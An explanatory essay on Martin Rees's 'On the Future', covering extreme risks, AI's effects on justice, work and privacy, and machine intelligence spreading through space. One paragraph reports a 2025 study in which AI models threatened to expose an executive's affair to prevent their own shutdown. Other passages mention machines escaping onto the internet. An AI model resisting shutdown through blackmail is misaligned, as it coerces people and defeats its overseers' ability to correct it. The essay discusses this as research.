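# Martin Rees's "On the Future": AI risk and post-human intelligence beyond Earth

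## The book, its author and its case for taking unlikely disasters seriously

*On the Future: Prospects for Humanity*, published by Princeton University Press in October 2018, is a short book about how science and technology may help or harm humanity in this century and far beyond. Martin Rees, who wrote it, is a British cosmologist, born in 1942, known for his work on black holes, quasars and the formation of galaxies. He was Astronomer Royal, an honorary post, from 1995 to 2025, and president of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, from 2005 to 2010. He has sat in the House of Lords since 2005. He also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

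In the original preface, Rees (2024), in *Sobre o Futuro*, the Portuguese edition, says he worked out the book's themes in talks to varied audiences, notably the BBC's annual Reith Lectures, which he gave in 2010. He had already turned those four lectures into a book, *From Here to Infinity*, more than doubling their length, as he recalls in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Martin Rees*. Many of the arguments in *On the Future* also appear, almost word for word, in lectures he gave before and after it. He says he writes as a scientist, a citizen and a worried member of the human species, and he warns that even experts have a poor record as forecasters.

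The first of the book's five chapters, "Deep in the Anthropocene", covers nuclear weapons, population, the loss of species and climate change. Rees's remedy is to deploy the right technology faster, not to slow it down. Chapter 2 is about biotechnology, computing, robotics and AI, which he expects to improve lives while exposing a connected world to new kinds of failure. In chapter 3 he turns to space and asks whether electronic minds will supplant organic ones, and whether they already exist elsewhere. Chapter 4, which he calls perhaps self-indulgent, is about the extent of physical reality and how much of it people can understand. In chapter 5 he returns to the present and discusses the institutions and scientific advice that global problems require.

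Rees wrote a new preface for the October 2021 paperback after the outbreak of COVID-19. According to SuperSummary's study guide *On the Future*, he says the pandemic demonstrated both halves of his case, since an interconnected world proved fragile and well-directed science produced vaccines quickly. He also cautions against preparing only for the last crisis, because a massive cyberattack, bioterrorism or an accidental nuclear war becomes more likely each year.

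### Why this century

Rees opens the book with imaginary aliens who have watched the Earth for all of its 45 million centuries. They would have seen slow change for nearly all of that time, until farming altered the vegetation in the last hundred centuries. Then, within just fifty years, carbon dioxide began to climb abnormally fast and rockets left the planet. This picture leads to his thesis that, as he put it in an interview for Carnegie Council's *On the Future* (2018), this is "the first century where one species, the human species, can determine" the planet's future.

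Rees distinguishes the present century from the twentieth, even though two governments then held enough thermonuclear weapons to wreck much of the world. In *The world in 2050 and beyond*, a lecture he first gave at Harvard, Rees (2014) recalls President Kennedy's reported view that the odds of disaster in the Cuban missile crisis lay "between one in three and evens". One difference is that a larger and more demanding population now strains the climate and the living world as a whole. The other is how many people could have the power to destroy. Building a hydrogen bomb in secret is hard, but Rees expects millions of people one day to have the means to misuse biotechnology, a danger on which he made a public bet with the psychologist Steven Pinker. His thesis concerns what humans are now able to do and does not predict that they will do it.

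### The fifty-fifty odds of 2003

Readers have often missed that distinction in Rees's earlier book, *Our Final Century*, published in Britain in May 2003 and in America as *Our Final Hour*. Rees put a question mark after the British title, but his publisher deleted it. Some accounts report that he gave humanity an even chance of extinction by 2100. The blurb on the bookseller QBD's page, *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, applies the 50/50 odds to "our species", and the British subtitle, *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, encouraged the same reading.

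The sentence in the book is narrower. It gives "our present civilisation" a chance "no better than 50-50" of lasting out the century. The diplomat and environmentalist Crispin Tickell quotes it and doubts the estimate in his review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot* (Tickell, 2003). A civilisation can end while most of its people live on. In section 1.1 of *On the Future*, Rees says he did not think humans would wipe themselves out but thought they would be lucky to avoid devastating breakdowns. When Gizmodo asked, nearly ten years after the 2003 book, whether the odds had changed, he answered "about the same" and went on to speak of something that would set civilisation back. In Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, an interview about the 2018 book, he called the end of the species "most unlikely".

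Rees has not always been so careful. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, Rees (2003) wrote that with millions of fingers on the button of a doomsday machine, one person's error "could do us all in", though he added that such an unstable situation might never arise. The New Statesman (2022) quotes him as saying that this may be the century "where we as humans destroy ourselves". Such remarks help to explain the misreading, but they do not change what the odds referred to.

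### From setback to extinction

Although extinction is unlikely, "On the Future" gives it its own section, 2.5, "Truly Existential Risks?". The section depends on distinguishing three outcomes that people conflate when they talk about "catastrophe".

A temporary setback may still be terrible. In *On the Future*, a House of Lords lecture drawn from the book, Rees (2019) points out that cities would be helpless without electricity and that shops would empty within days if supply chains failed. He thinks modern societies are more brittle than medieval ones in this respect. English villages kept functioning after the Black Death halved their populations, but today serious unrest could begin once hospitals overflowed, which would happen before even one percent of people had died. An unrecoverable collapse is worse, because the survivors and their descendants never rebuild, and extinction leaves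 no survivors at all. Global networks make an unrecoverable collapse easier to imagine than it once was, since a breakdown that reaches every region leaves no intact neighbour to help with repairs.

The usual definition of existential risk includes both unrecoverable collapse and extinction. Rees tends to reserve "existential" for threats that could kill everyone, and most of the dangers that concern him are less severe. In the Futures Podcast episode *Ensuring Humanity's Survival w/ Lord Martin Rees*, he said he prefers to speak of "extreme" threats, because people can then take a threat seriously without having to imagine everyone dying.

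### Experiments that might destroy the Earth

Rees takes his example of a disaster that really would leave no survivors from his own field. Physicists who worked on the atomic bomb wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Before the first test, in New Mexico in 1945, Hans Bethe and two colleagues examined the question and found a large margin of safety.

Similar worries later arose about the particle accelerators at Brookhaven, in New York State, and at Geneva, which smash atoms together at extraordinary concentrations of energy. One fear was that a collision might create a strangelet, a hypothetical speck of a different form of matter, which would convert the ordinary matter around it until the whole Earth had changed. Another was that a collision might trigger a "phase transition" in space itself, somewhat like the sudden freezing of supercooled water,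 that would tear apart everything made of atoms.

Rees was one of those who offered reassurance. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, collide in the Galaxy at much higher energies than any accelerator reaches, and space has survived. They have also penetrated white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are very dense, without turning them into strangelets. This argument has the merit of relying on what has already happened and hardly at all on theory. It would not cover an experiment that created conditions with no precedent anywhere in the cosmos, and Rees wants physicists to be cautious about such experiments.

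One possible limit on an acceptable risk is one in ten million, roughly the chance that an asteroid big enough to cause global devastation will strike within the next year. In *Existential Risks*, a paper he wrote for a Vatican conference in 2014, Rees finds this too lax. People put up with the risk from asteroids because they can do little about it, and that is no reason to accept an avoidable risk of the same size. He notes that designers of nuclear power stations must persuade regulators that the chance of a meltdown is below one in a million per year. He suggests that when the whole Earth is at stake, the public might properly demand a limit of one in a billion, or even one in a trillion.

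A simple calculation illustrates why the difference matters. With 8 billion people alive, a one-in-ten-million risk of extinction means 800 expected deaths (8,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000), while a one-in-a-billion risk means 8. These figures are averages, since in reality either everyone would die or no one would. But anyone who would refuse an experiment certain to kill 800 people has some reason to refuse one with a one-in-ten-million risk of extinction.

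Somebody has to certify the number. Rees would happily give odds of a billion to one against the Sun failing to rise tomorrow, or against a fair die landing on six a hundred times running, because people understand sunrises and dice well. But people don't understand the frontier of physics well, and if a congressional committee asked him whether there was really less than one chance in a billion that he was wrong about it, he says he would "feel uncomfortable saying yes".

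His discomfort can be put as a sum. The total risk has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(theory right) × P(disaster if right) + P(theory wrong) × P(disaster if wrong)

Suppose the theory gives odds of disaster of one in a billion, but has a one in ten thousand chance of being wrong in a way that matters, in which case the danger is one in a thousand. These numbers are invented but not unreasonable. The second part of the sum is then 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or one in ten million, which brings the expected deaths back to about 800. A more precise calculation within the theory would barely lower that figure, but independent evidence, such as that from cosmic rays, could lower it much more.

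Rees does not conclude that physicists should stop. If the same committee had asked whether the experiment might reveal a new source of energy for the world, he would again have given long odds against it. The comparison is therefore between two very unlikely events, one hugely beneficial and one catastrophic. A rule that forbids anything conceivably dangerous has what the physicist Freeman Dyson called "the hidden cost of saying no".

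### Counting future people

The calculations so far count only people now alive. Whether to count future people too is an ethical question that Rees takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. How much worse is a disaster that kills everybody than one that kills 90 percent of humanity? With today's population of 8 billion, it would kill 800 million more people. Many people would call extinction incomparably worse, however, because it would also rule out the billions or trillions of people who would otherwise have lived, and any post-human descendants who might have followed them.

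If the illustration also includes a trillion future people, the expected loss from the one-in-a-billion risk rises from 8 lives to about 1,008, and the expected loss from the one-in-ten-million risk rises to about 100,800. The loss from the 90 percent disaster stays near 7.2 billion, as long as the survivors recover and their descendants fill the same long future. A collapse without recovery could also lose most of those future lives, which is why the definition of existential risk includes unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction.

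In section 2.5 Rees also reports an objection from some philosophers, who deny that merely possible people should count as much as actual ones. They think morality requires us to make people happy but not to create more happy people. If they are right that someone who never exists suffers no loss, the trillion is no longer counted and the totals return to 8 and 800. Rees adds, partly in jest, that if aliens already exist, human expansion might squeeze their habitats and lower the total contentment in the cosmos, so a larger human future would not automatically be a gain.

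Rees leaves the dispute open, and much of his practical case doesn't depend on Parfit's reasoning. At Harvard he said that researchers into extreme risks would justify their cost if they cut the probability of a catastrophe "by one in the sixth decimal place". Cutting the probability of extinction by one in a million would save an expected 8,000 lives among people already living. The trillion affects how far extinction should outrank more probable disasters that most people would survive, and readers who reject Parfit's reasoning can consistently disagree about that ranking with those who accept it.

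### Unfamiliar and improbable

Rees denies that the probabilities of these disasters are known to be tiny. Asteroid impacts have a long record, and the yearly risk is no greater for us than it was for the Neanderthals. But there is no such record for engineered viruses or for a machine that takes over from its makers. A short period without disaster proves little, because a danger with a one percent chance of striking each year would still have about a 45 percent chance of not striking in eighty years. Rees grants that some of the scenarios are science fiction, and part of the job he set CSER was to separate those from the ones that could become real.

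Rees uses the COVID-19 pandemic as his example. In February 2019 he warned in the House of Lords that air travel could carry a disease around the world within days. Two years later, in *How easy would it be to snuff out humanity this century?*, Rees (2021) asked why even rich countries had been so unprepared for COVID-19. He answered that politicians and the public think locally and in the short term, and that they ignore a maxim he credits to the statistician Nate Silver: "the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable." He also uses this maxim to close his argument in section 2.5.

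## AI and robots on Earth: present harms and machines that may surpass us

Rees counts a machine taking over from its makers among the dangers for which there is no track record. In sections 2.2 to 2.4 of *On the Future*, he describes what AI could already do in 2018, then discusses the harm it might do to justice, privacy and employment, and finally asks whether machines might surpass people altogether. In *Curtains For Us All?*, Rees (2017) calls himself a follower of the subject and "in no sense an expert", though he had got to know people at DeepMind, Google's AI company in London.

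### Fast learners and clumsy robots

Rees was most impressed by AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that reached championship standard at the board game Go from the rules alone, without studying human games. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, had relied on expert players who helped program it in detail. The first version of AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, studied human games before it played against itself.

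A neural network takes a position and produces a list of promising moves and an estimate of who will win. The program uses both to search ahead and choose a move. After many games against itself, it adjusts the network so that its suggested moves come closer to those the search selected, and its estimates come closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the process repeats. AlphaZero, a successor that also plays chess and shogi, overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training and AlphaGo after eight, according to lecture slides by DeepMind (2020).

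Rees attributes such successes to speed and "brute force", since the machine could complete several games every second. This explanation fits the training better than the play. According to the same slides, a conventional chess engine examines tens of millions of positions for each decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands and a human grandmaster hundreds. AlphaZero won while examining about a thousandth as many positions as its rival, though still about a hundred times as many as a grandmaster.

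Rees was much less impressed by robots. In a 2017 lecture at Bath, he said they were clumsier than a child at moving pieces on a real chessboard, and couldn't tie shoelaces or cut old people's toenails. He also contrasts the hundreds of kilowatts that AlphaGo consumed with the roughly thirty watts used by a human brain, which can do much more than play Go. Malik (2018), in *AI needs power lots of it*, cites an estimate of 300 kilowatts for AlphaGo, 10,000 times Rees's figure for the brain. The comparison shows how inefficient the hardware was, but it gives little reason to think that a machine couldn't do what a brain does, given enough electricity.

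### Decisions that nobody can explain

The designers of a program that teaches itself may be unable to explain its choices. This is merely intriguing in Go, but if an algorithm sends someone to prison, recommends surgery or lowers a credit rating, Rees thinks the person is entitled to know the reasons and contest them. He would be uneasy about handing over such decisions even with compelling evidence that machines made better ones on average. At an event reported by Vodafone (2018), he said that humans should keep authority over the systems.

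The economist Robin Hanson replied in *On the Future by Rees*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that people already live this way. He wrote that nobody knows exactly why they have their credit rating, and that opaque algorithms already influence many medical choices.

Hanson is right about the facts, and Rees's examples do suggest a more transparent past than the real one. But if a company hides the reasons for a decision by keeping its formula secret, a court or regulator can order the company to disclose it. A large neural network may have no readable formula to disclose. Rees makes this point himself when he says that engineers can't always track down a bug in an AI system. One unaccountable system also doesn't justify building another, and Hanson's examples might equally support requiring credit agencies to explain their decisions.

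Deciding whether to use an opaque system is harder when it is more accurate than human experts. Suppose a panel of doctors wrongly refuses surgery to eight patients in a hundred, and an algorithm wrongly refuses only five. Rejecting the algorithm on principle would mean wrongly refusing three more patients. If a human reviewer corrected two of the algorithm's five errors without overturning any correct decisions, only three patients would be wrongly refused. Rees's case for a right of appeal is therefore stronger than his case for unease, because patients can have a right of appeal without giving up the algorithm's lower error rate.

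### Surveillance, fakes and weapons

Rees expects records of people's movements, health and finances to be held by what he calls a "multinational quasi-monopoly". The data might help medical research, but control of this data is already shifting power from governments to companies. In his House of Lords lecture, he asked the audience whether they would be happy for a stranger in a restaurant to identify them by facial recognition. He also raised the prospect of fake videos so convincing that nobody could trust visual evidence, and of machines that write emails in a particular person's style.

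Rees's remedy here is vaguer. On the Futures Podcast he called for public discussion of the uses of AI, so that no conglomerate gains too much power. His model is the philosopher Mary Warnock's committee, which in the 1980s consulted parliament, the public and religious leaders before settling on a fourteen-day limit for research on human embryos. But he also thinks people will have to accept more intrusive surveillance to catch the lone fanatic with a virus or a cyberweapon. He recognises the tension between privacy, security and freedom but doesn't say how to resolve it.

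Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, can also use facial recognition. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, Rees is particularly worried about weapons that could recognise an individual's face and kill that person. His reasoning about regulation suggests that a treaty against such weapons would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can look for the large, specialised plants that make material for nuclear bombs, but cameras, small drones and recognition software all have ordinary uses.

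### Work, wages and care

In section 2.3, Rees expects machines to take over much of manufacturing and retail distribution, and many white-collar tasks, including routine legal work, accountancy, coding, medical diagnosis and even surgery. He thinks plumbers and gardeners are safer because they work in unpredictable physical surroundings. He doesn't claim to know whether AI will eventually create as many jobs as it destroys, as the car did. But he is sure that it will make a small group of innovators and companies very rich, and that a healthy society will have to redistribute the money.

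One way to do so is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. Rees prefers paying people to do useful work. In a 2019 interview with Robert McLachlan for the Planetary Ecology blog, he proposed taxing the owners of robots and using the money to employ carers and teachers' aides. People who had lost "mind-numbing" jobs in call centres and warehouses would gain secure, respected ones, and the old and the young would be better looked after.

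Rees (2020), in *Visions of the technological future*, bases part of his argument on the choices of the rich, who can choose most freely and employ nannies, personal trainers and human caregivers. He concludes that governments should provide everyone with the kind of support the rich choose for themselves. Rees (2019), in *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond*, also writes that people hope for a carer with "real, not synthetic, empathy" when they are old.

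This idea is attractive because it spends the gains from automation on something in short supply, but it doesn't do everything a universal income would. A redundant accountant may make a poor carer, and some people can't work at all. Rees's plan also depends on taxing companies that can move their profits across borders, even though he often says that nobody can enforce rules on biotechnology worldwide any more than they can enforce the tax laws.

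Robots also make it harder for poor countries to grow as South Korea and Vietnam did, by manufacturing more cheaply than Europe and North America, because rich countries can now bring factories home. Taxing robots in Britain to pay British carers would not help workers in Nigeria. Rees therefore wants rich countries to finance development in Africa on the scale of the Marshall Plan, the American programme that helped to rebuild Europe after the Second World War.

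### Could machines match people?

Human-level AI means a machine that matches people across most mental tasks, including dealing with other people and the physical world. In section 2.4 Rees gives a reason why success at Go may not quickly lead to human-level AI. Every game ends in a win or a loss, so the machine always learns whether it did well, and a program that plays five games a second completes 432,000 in a day. A machine gets no such score when it tries to comfort a child or understand a joke. To learn these things by observation, it would have to watch real people in their homes and workplaces in real time.

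Rees worries that a very capable machine that had learned little about people might pursue its goal obsessively because it lacked the common sense to know when to stop. A lecturer at Gresham College (2023) illustrated the problem with an imaginary robot sent out for coffee. The robot finds the café kitchen on fire, brews the coffee in the flames and comes back with it, its body charred and half melted. Its owner then tells it that coffee isn't that important if there are physical obstacles. On its next trip, the robot notices rain and comes home without coffee. Each new instruction corrects one error but allows another, because the owner can't list all the trade-offs that a person would make without thinking.

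Common sense may not be enough, though. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave sixteen leading AI models access to email at an invented company. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Models from several developers threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, and some first noted in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical. No real person was involved, and the researchers had deliberately left the models few other options. Still, ignorance of human norms can't fully explain this behaviour. Unlike the coffee robot, some of these models could state the relevant norm but failed to act on it, a fault that Rees's account of the problem leaves out.

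At the extreme, Rees imagines a machine that gets loose on the internet and the devices connected to it. It might have goals unrelated to human wishes, or "even treat humans as an encumbrance", as Rees (2015) wrote in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*. Such a machine would be more dangerous still if it could improve itself. The futurist Ray Kurzweil argues that once machines surpass people, they will design better machines, which will in turn design better ones. He calls this intelligence explosion the singularity.

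Whether machines designing better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion depends on how long each generation takes. Suppose the first generation needs ten years to design the second, and each later generation needs half as long as the one before. The total time, 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, never exceeds twenty years, however many generations there are. If every generation took ten years, progress would be steady, and if each improvement were harder to find than the last, progress would slow down. Experiments, factories and power supplies would also set limits. Rees reports Kurzweil's forecast without endorsing its timing. In the Bath lecture he said human-level AI might take decades or centuries.

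### Whether to act now

Experts disagree about how seriously to take these risks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, are among those who want guidelines now. Rees knows DeepMind well, and in the preface to the Swedish edition he lists Hassabis among the friends with expert knowledge who contributed to the book (Rees, 2019). Rees reports that such researchers also consider the order in which technologies arrive, since a safeguard invented after the machine that needs it may come too late.

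Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, faults the usual way of building AI, in which designers give a system a fixed objective to maximise. He thinks this will become increasingly unworkable in the real world because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. He would instead make machines uncertain about what people want and have them learn this from people's behaviour. Rees, in his endorsement of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, praises it for avoiding "both hype and scaremongering". But Russell's remedy requires machines to learn about people, which Rees thinks will be very hard for them.

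The roboticist Rodney Brooks takes the other side, expecting "real stupidity" to worry people more than artificial intelligence for many decades. His scepticism comes from long experience of building machines. When he lectured at the University of Oxford (2018), his host said his approach to robotics had contributed to machines on Mars, bomb-disposal robots in Afghanistan and Iraq, and vacuum cleaners in tens of millions of homes.

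Rees thinks the two camps disagree less than they seem to. He wrote in 2015 that they differ about "the rate of travel, not the direction of travel". A difference of a few centuries matters little to a cosmologist considering the billions of years ahead, but timing is the main question for a government. If human-level AI is three hundred years away, rules written now will probably be useless, and if it is ten years away, they may be overdue.

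Rees later became more cautious about the pace of AI progress. In Digital Science's *Professor Lord Martin Rees on artificial intelligence*, he says the hype is exaggerated and that people should worry more about systems going wrong than about a superintelligent takeover. He expects AI to advance quickly and then level off, as space travel did. His own remarks from 2017 weaken that comparison. He said then that America cut its spending on space once it had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon, and that the AI boom differed from earlier ones because it had attracted large commercial sponsors. Space travel stalled when funding fell, so the comparison gives little reason to expect AI to level off while investors keep funding it.

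In the preface to the 2021 paperback, Rees asks whether nations should yield some sovereignty to new bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. In a 2018 Carnegie Council interview, he said such authorities might be necessary for health, energy and water, but he doubted that anyone could enforce rules on biotechnology and cyberweapons. He told Andy Fitch, in the interview *In a Universe which Keeps Bifurcating*, that the risks from AI might need a global organisation too. The nuclear comparison fits the training of the largest AI models better than Rees's doubts suggest, because companies train them in huge data centres, which inspectors could find. Once a model exists, however, people can copy it and run it in many places, which makes inspection much harder.

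### The judgements of 2018 in 2026

Rees was right to include coding among the exposed jobs, at a time when many people recommended it as a safe career. Programmers now routinely have AI write code, and young workers may be feeling the effect first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records to study employment after generative AI came into wide use. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development, had fallen by 13 percent relative to that of their peers in less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Rees wrote in 2019 that machines would "supplement, if not replace" such work, which fits this evidence better than simple replacement does.

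His doubts about driverless cars on ordinary roads have held up less well. He wondered how a car would tell whether a sudden obstruction was a paper bag, a dog or a child. By 2025 Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver on ordinary streets in several American cities. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This supports Rees's forecast at Bath that a car's judgement would never be perfect but would be better than the average driver's. It doesn't prove that the cars could manage everywhere. In Highways News' *A fascinating social experiment*, a professor at University College London points out that London's streets are more chaotic and its zebra crossings "far from machine-readable".

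The barrier to learning about people turned out to be lower than Rees supposed. He imagined machines watching people live, whereas language models learned from an enormous written record, in which each next word gives them a right answer to check a guess against, much as the result of a game did for AlphaGo Zero. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' specialised models did. A choice in a laboratory is much simpler than a family quarrel, and written text gives a robot no practice at physical tasks such as cutting toenails, but a shortage of feedback no longer looks like a general obstacle to learning how people behave.

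There is still no binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed the subject at United Nations meetings in Geneva for more than a decade, but the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. Even if they accepted a treaty, inspection would still be a problem.

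## Why Rees expects inorganic intelligence to spread through space

Rees would like governments to regulate AI and human enhancement on Earth, though he doubts that they could enforce the rules. In sections 3.3 to 3.5 of *On the Future*, he considers what might happen in places that no regulator can reach. He expects descendants of humanity to leave the Earth, become machines and spread among the stars. His reasoning has six steps:

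1. Robots explore space ever better and more cheaply, so governments lose their practical reason to send astronauts. Privately funded risk-takers will still go, but few others will follow them.
2. Settlers on Mars will be badly adapted to the planet and beyond the reach of regulators on Earth, so they will redesign themselves.
3. Genetic modification and cyborg technology, meaning devices joined to a living body or brain, may eventually lead to fully inorganic minds.
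4. Inorganic minds need no atmosphere and may prefer zero gravity, so they will develop in deep space.
5. Chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of organic brains. Electronic brains escape those limits and will far surpass them.
6. Machines that are nearly immortal can make journeys between the stars that would outlast any human.

### Who would go to Mars

In an essay for OpenMind, a website run by the Spanish bank BBVA, Rees says that "as a scientist or practical man" he sees little purpose in human spaceflight, although he calls himself an enthusiast for it and remembers the Apollo landings with excitement. A geologist on Mars might notice something that a rover misses, but robots keep improving and astronauts remain far more expensive.

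Part of the expense comes from public attitudes to risk. The space shuttle flew 135 times and failed twice. Rees told Carnegie Council that many test pilots would accept those odds, but that each failure was a national trauma, so NASA can't send people into space without huge expense. Companies such as SpaceX and Blue Origin can carry volunteers who accept the danger, perhaps even with one-way tickets. He dislikes the phrase "space tourism" because it makes these trips sound routine.

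Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wants to build a city on Mars for a million people, or one in 8,000 of those now alive. The physicist Stephen Hawking said in 2017 that humans should settle another planet within about a century. Rees named both men in his House of Lords lecture and called it "a dangerous delusion" to think that space offers an escape from Earth's problems. Nowhere else in the solar system is as mild as Antarctica or the top of Everest, and he thinks dealing with climate change would be far easier than making Mars habitable.

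Rees and Musk disagree less than the word "delusion" suggests. In the BBVA essay, Rees accepts that self-sustaining communities away from the Earth would allow advanced life to survive the worst catastrophe here, which is also one of Musk's main arguments. That survival is valuable to anyone who gives moral weight to future generations, as Parfit did, but the communities would not help the 7,999 people in every 8,000 who stay behind.

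### From settlers to machines

Rees hopes that a few people will be living on Mars by the end of the century. He thinks they will matter far more than such a small group normally would, because they will have a strong motive to change their bodies and the freedom to do it. People on Earth have less reason to change because they are already well adapted to their surroundings. Rees also wants to restrict enhancement on Earth, partly because giving some people genetic advantages would create a deeper inequality than any that exists now.

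Gene editing can already correct some faults in single genes, but traits such as size and intelligence depend on many genes. Rees says that engineers would first have to find the right combination, perhaps by using AI to study a very large sample, and then synthesise a matching genome. He expects both to be possible by 2050 or a little later. He told the science magazine Nautilus that these "crazy pioneers" would become a different species within a few hundred years. His forecast depends on deliberate design, because three hundred years is only about twelve human generations, too few for natural selection to produce a new species.

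Redesigned settlers would still be organic, and Rees gives little detail about how they would become inorganic. He suggests that they might link their brains to computers and eventually download themselves into machines. Kurzweil hopes to do this and wants his body frozen until it becomes possible, but Rees says he would rather end his days "in an English churchyard than an American refrigerator". In his American Philosophical Society lecture, Rees asks whether a downloaded brain would still be "you", and whether a mind could exist at all without a body's senses.

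The puzzle about identity matters much less to Rees's forecast than to anyone thinking of downloading themselves, because the settlers could build intelligent machines without becoming them.

Inorganic minds would gain little from living on a planet. Machines don't need air or liquid water, and large structures in zero gravity don't have to support their own weight. Moons and asteroids could supply the materials. Power would be harder to find far from a star. Pluto is about forty times as far from the Sun as Earth, so sunlight there is about 1/1,600 as strong. In Nautilus' *If Aliens Exist, Here's How We'll Find Them*, Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio name hydrogen fusion as the main long-term alternative to starlight.

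### The limits on computers

In his Nierenberg Prize lecture, Rees said that computers face "fewer limits" than brains. This is more defensible than his claim in a 2015 essay on organic intelligence that "no such limits" constrain silicon-based computers. The claim in the essay is too strong if it means that computers have no physical limits of their own.

One limit is heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of energy:

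E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, far less than present chips use. A computer that erased nothing could in principle use less energy than this, but correcting errors normally involves erasing information. Because the minimum is lower at lower temperatures, Rees suggests in The Conversation that intelligent machines might move far from any star, or hibernate for billions of years until the universe is colder.

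But cold also limits how fast a machine can compute, because a machine in empty space can lose heat only by radiating it, at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. If the machine cools from 300 to 30 kelvin, erasing a bit takes a tenth as much energy, but each square metre of its surface radiates only a ten-thousandth as much heat. With the same surface area, it can therefore erase only a thousandth as many bits per second. It can do ten times as much thinking with the same fuel, but much more slowly, which might suit an entity that has a billion years available.

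The speed of light also limits how large a single electronic mind could be. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, fast enough to cross a human brain in about 1.5 milliseconds. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so an electronic brain could be hundreds of kilometres wide and still coordinate its parts as quickly as a human brain does. A machine as wide as the Earth's orbit would need almost seventeen minutes to send a signal from one side to the other, so it might behave more like a society than a single mind.

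Rees and Livio also accept that the supply of matter and energy is finite. But all these limits are so far above the capacity of a brain weighing about 1.4 kilograms that machines still have a large advantage. The physics supports the claim that machines could do much more computation than brains, but it doesn't settle whether more computation brings deeper understanding.

### Crossing the Galaxy

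The Voyager 1 spacecraft is travelling at about 17 kilometres per second. At that speed it would take about 75,000 years to cover the 4.2 light-years to the nearest star. In the book, Rees mentions lightweight craft that lasers might push to 20 percent of the speed of light. Such a probe would take about 21 years to reach the nearest star and 500,000 years to cross the Galaxy, which is roughly 100,000 light-years wide.

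Those times are for very small probes. Bringing one gram to 20 percent of light speed takes about 1.8 trillion joules, or half a million kilowatt-hours. A 1,000-tonne ship would need a billion times as much energy, about three years of the world's present use. It would also need a way to stop when it arrived.

Near-immortality helps because it makes slow journeys acceptable. At 1 percent of light speed, the same ship needs only 1/400 of the energy. It would reach the nearest star in about 420 years and cross the Galaxy in ten million years. Rees and Livio estimate that machines could colonise the Galaxy, even with known propellants, in less than the 500 million years since the Cambrian explosion. To cross the Galaxy in that time, a craft would have to average about 60 kilometres per second, about three and a half times Voyager 1's speed. That seems possible if the machines can repair or copy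 themselves for the whole journey.

In the BBVA essay, however, Rees asks whether those able to make the journey would have "sufficient motive" to go. Travellers would already know from telescopes and robotic probes what they would find. Living worlds might attract them as the Pacific islands attracted Captain Cook. If every world were sterile, the only motive would be to gain resources and energy, and simpler robots could do that. Rees thinks that humans can't predict what post-humans would want. Centauri Dreams' *Is Interstellar Flight Inevitable?* (2023) reports that he has borrowed Darwin's remark that a dog might as well speculate on the mind of Newton.

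### Why an alien would probably be electronic

Rees applies the same reasoning to other planets. If life began on many of them and sometimes followed a path like ours, it would be a remarkable coincidence for any of them to be at our stage now. A planet that lagged behind ours would show no sign of technology, but life around a star older than the Sun could be a billion years ahead. If organic beings use advanced technology for only a few thousand years before machines replace them, and the machines last for billions of years, an astronomer is very unlikely to find a civilization in its organic stage.

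For example, suppose that 10,000 years of organic technology are followed by a billion years of machines, and that both are equally easy to detect:

P(organic) = 10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 1,000,000,000) ≈ 1 in 100,000

If the machines also last only 10,000 years, the odds are even.

Rees's argument works even if few civilisations make the change to machines. If only one organic civilisation in a thousand leaves machines that last a billion years, the average civilisation contributes a million machine years and 10,000 organic ones, so the chance of detecting the organic stage is only about 1 percent. The odds become even when just one civilisation in 100,000 leaves such machines. A reader can therefore doubt much of Rees's account of Mars and still accept his conclusion about aliens, as long as some machines last for a very long time.

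Machine intelligence may not outlast organic intelligence. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) discusses a paper in which the astronomer Michael Garrett considers whether advanced AI might cut short the life of any technological civilisation. If AI destroyed its makers and then failed too, the period of machine intelligence would be too short to outweigh the organic one.

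The machines may also be harder to detect. Rees suggests that some could live contemplative lives and do nothing to reveal themselves. If each were detectable for only one year in every 100,000, the odds would be even again, and electronic intelligence could be most of the intelligence in the Galaxy but not most of what is detectable.

Long-lived machines also make it harder to answer the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about alien civilisations, "Where is everybody?" The Drake equation estimates how many detectable civilisations the Galaxy contains, and one of its terms is how long each remains detectable. Suppose one technological species arises every million years. If each lasts 10,000 years, the average number present is 0.01, so the Galaxy usually has none. If each leaves machines that last a billion years, there are about a thousand at any time.

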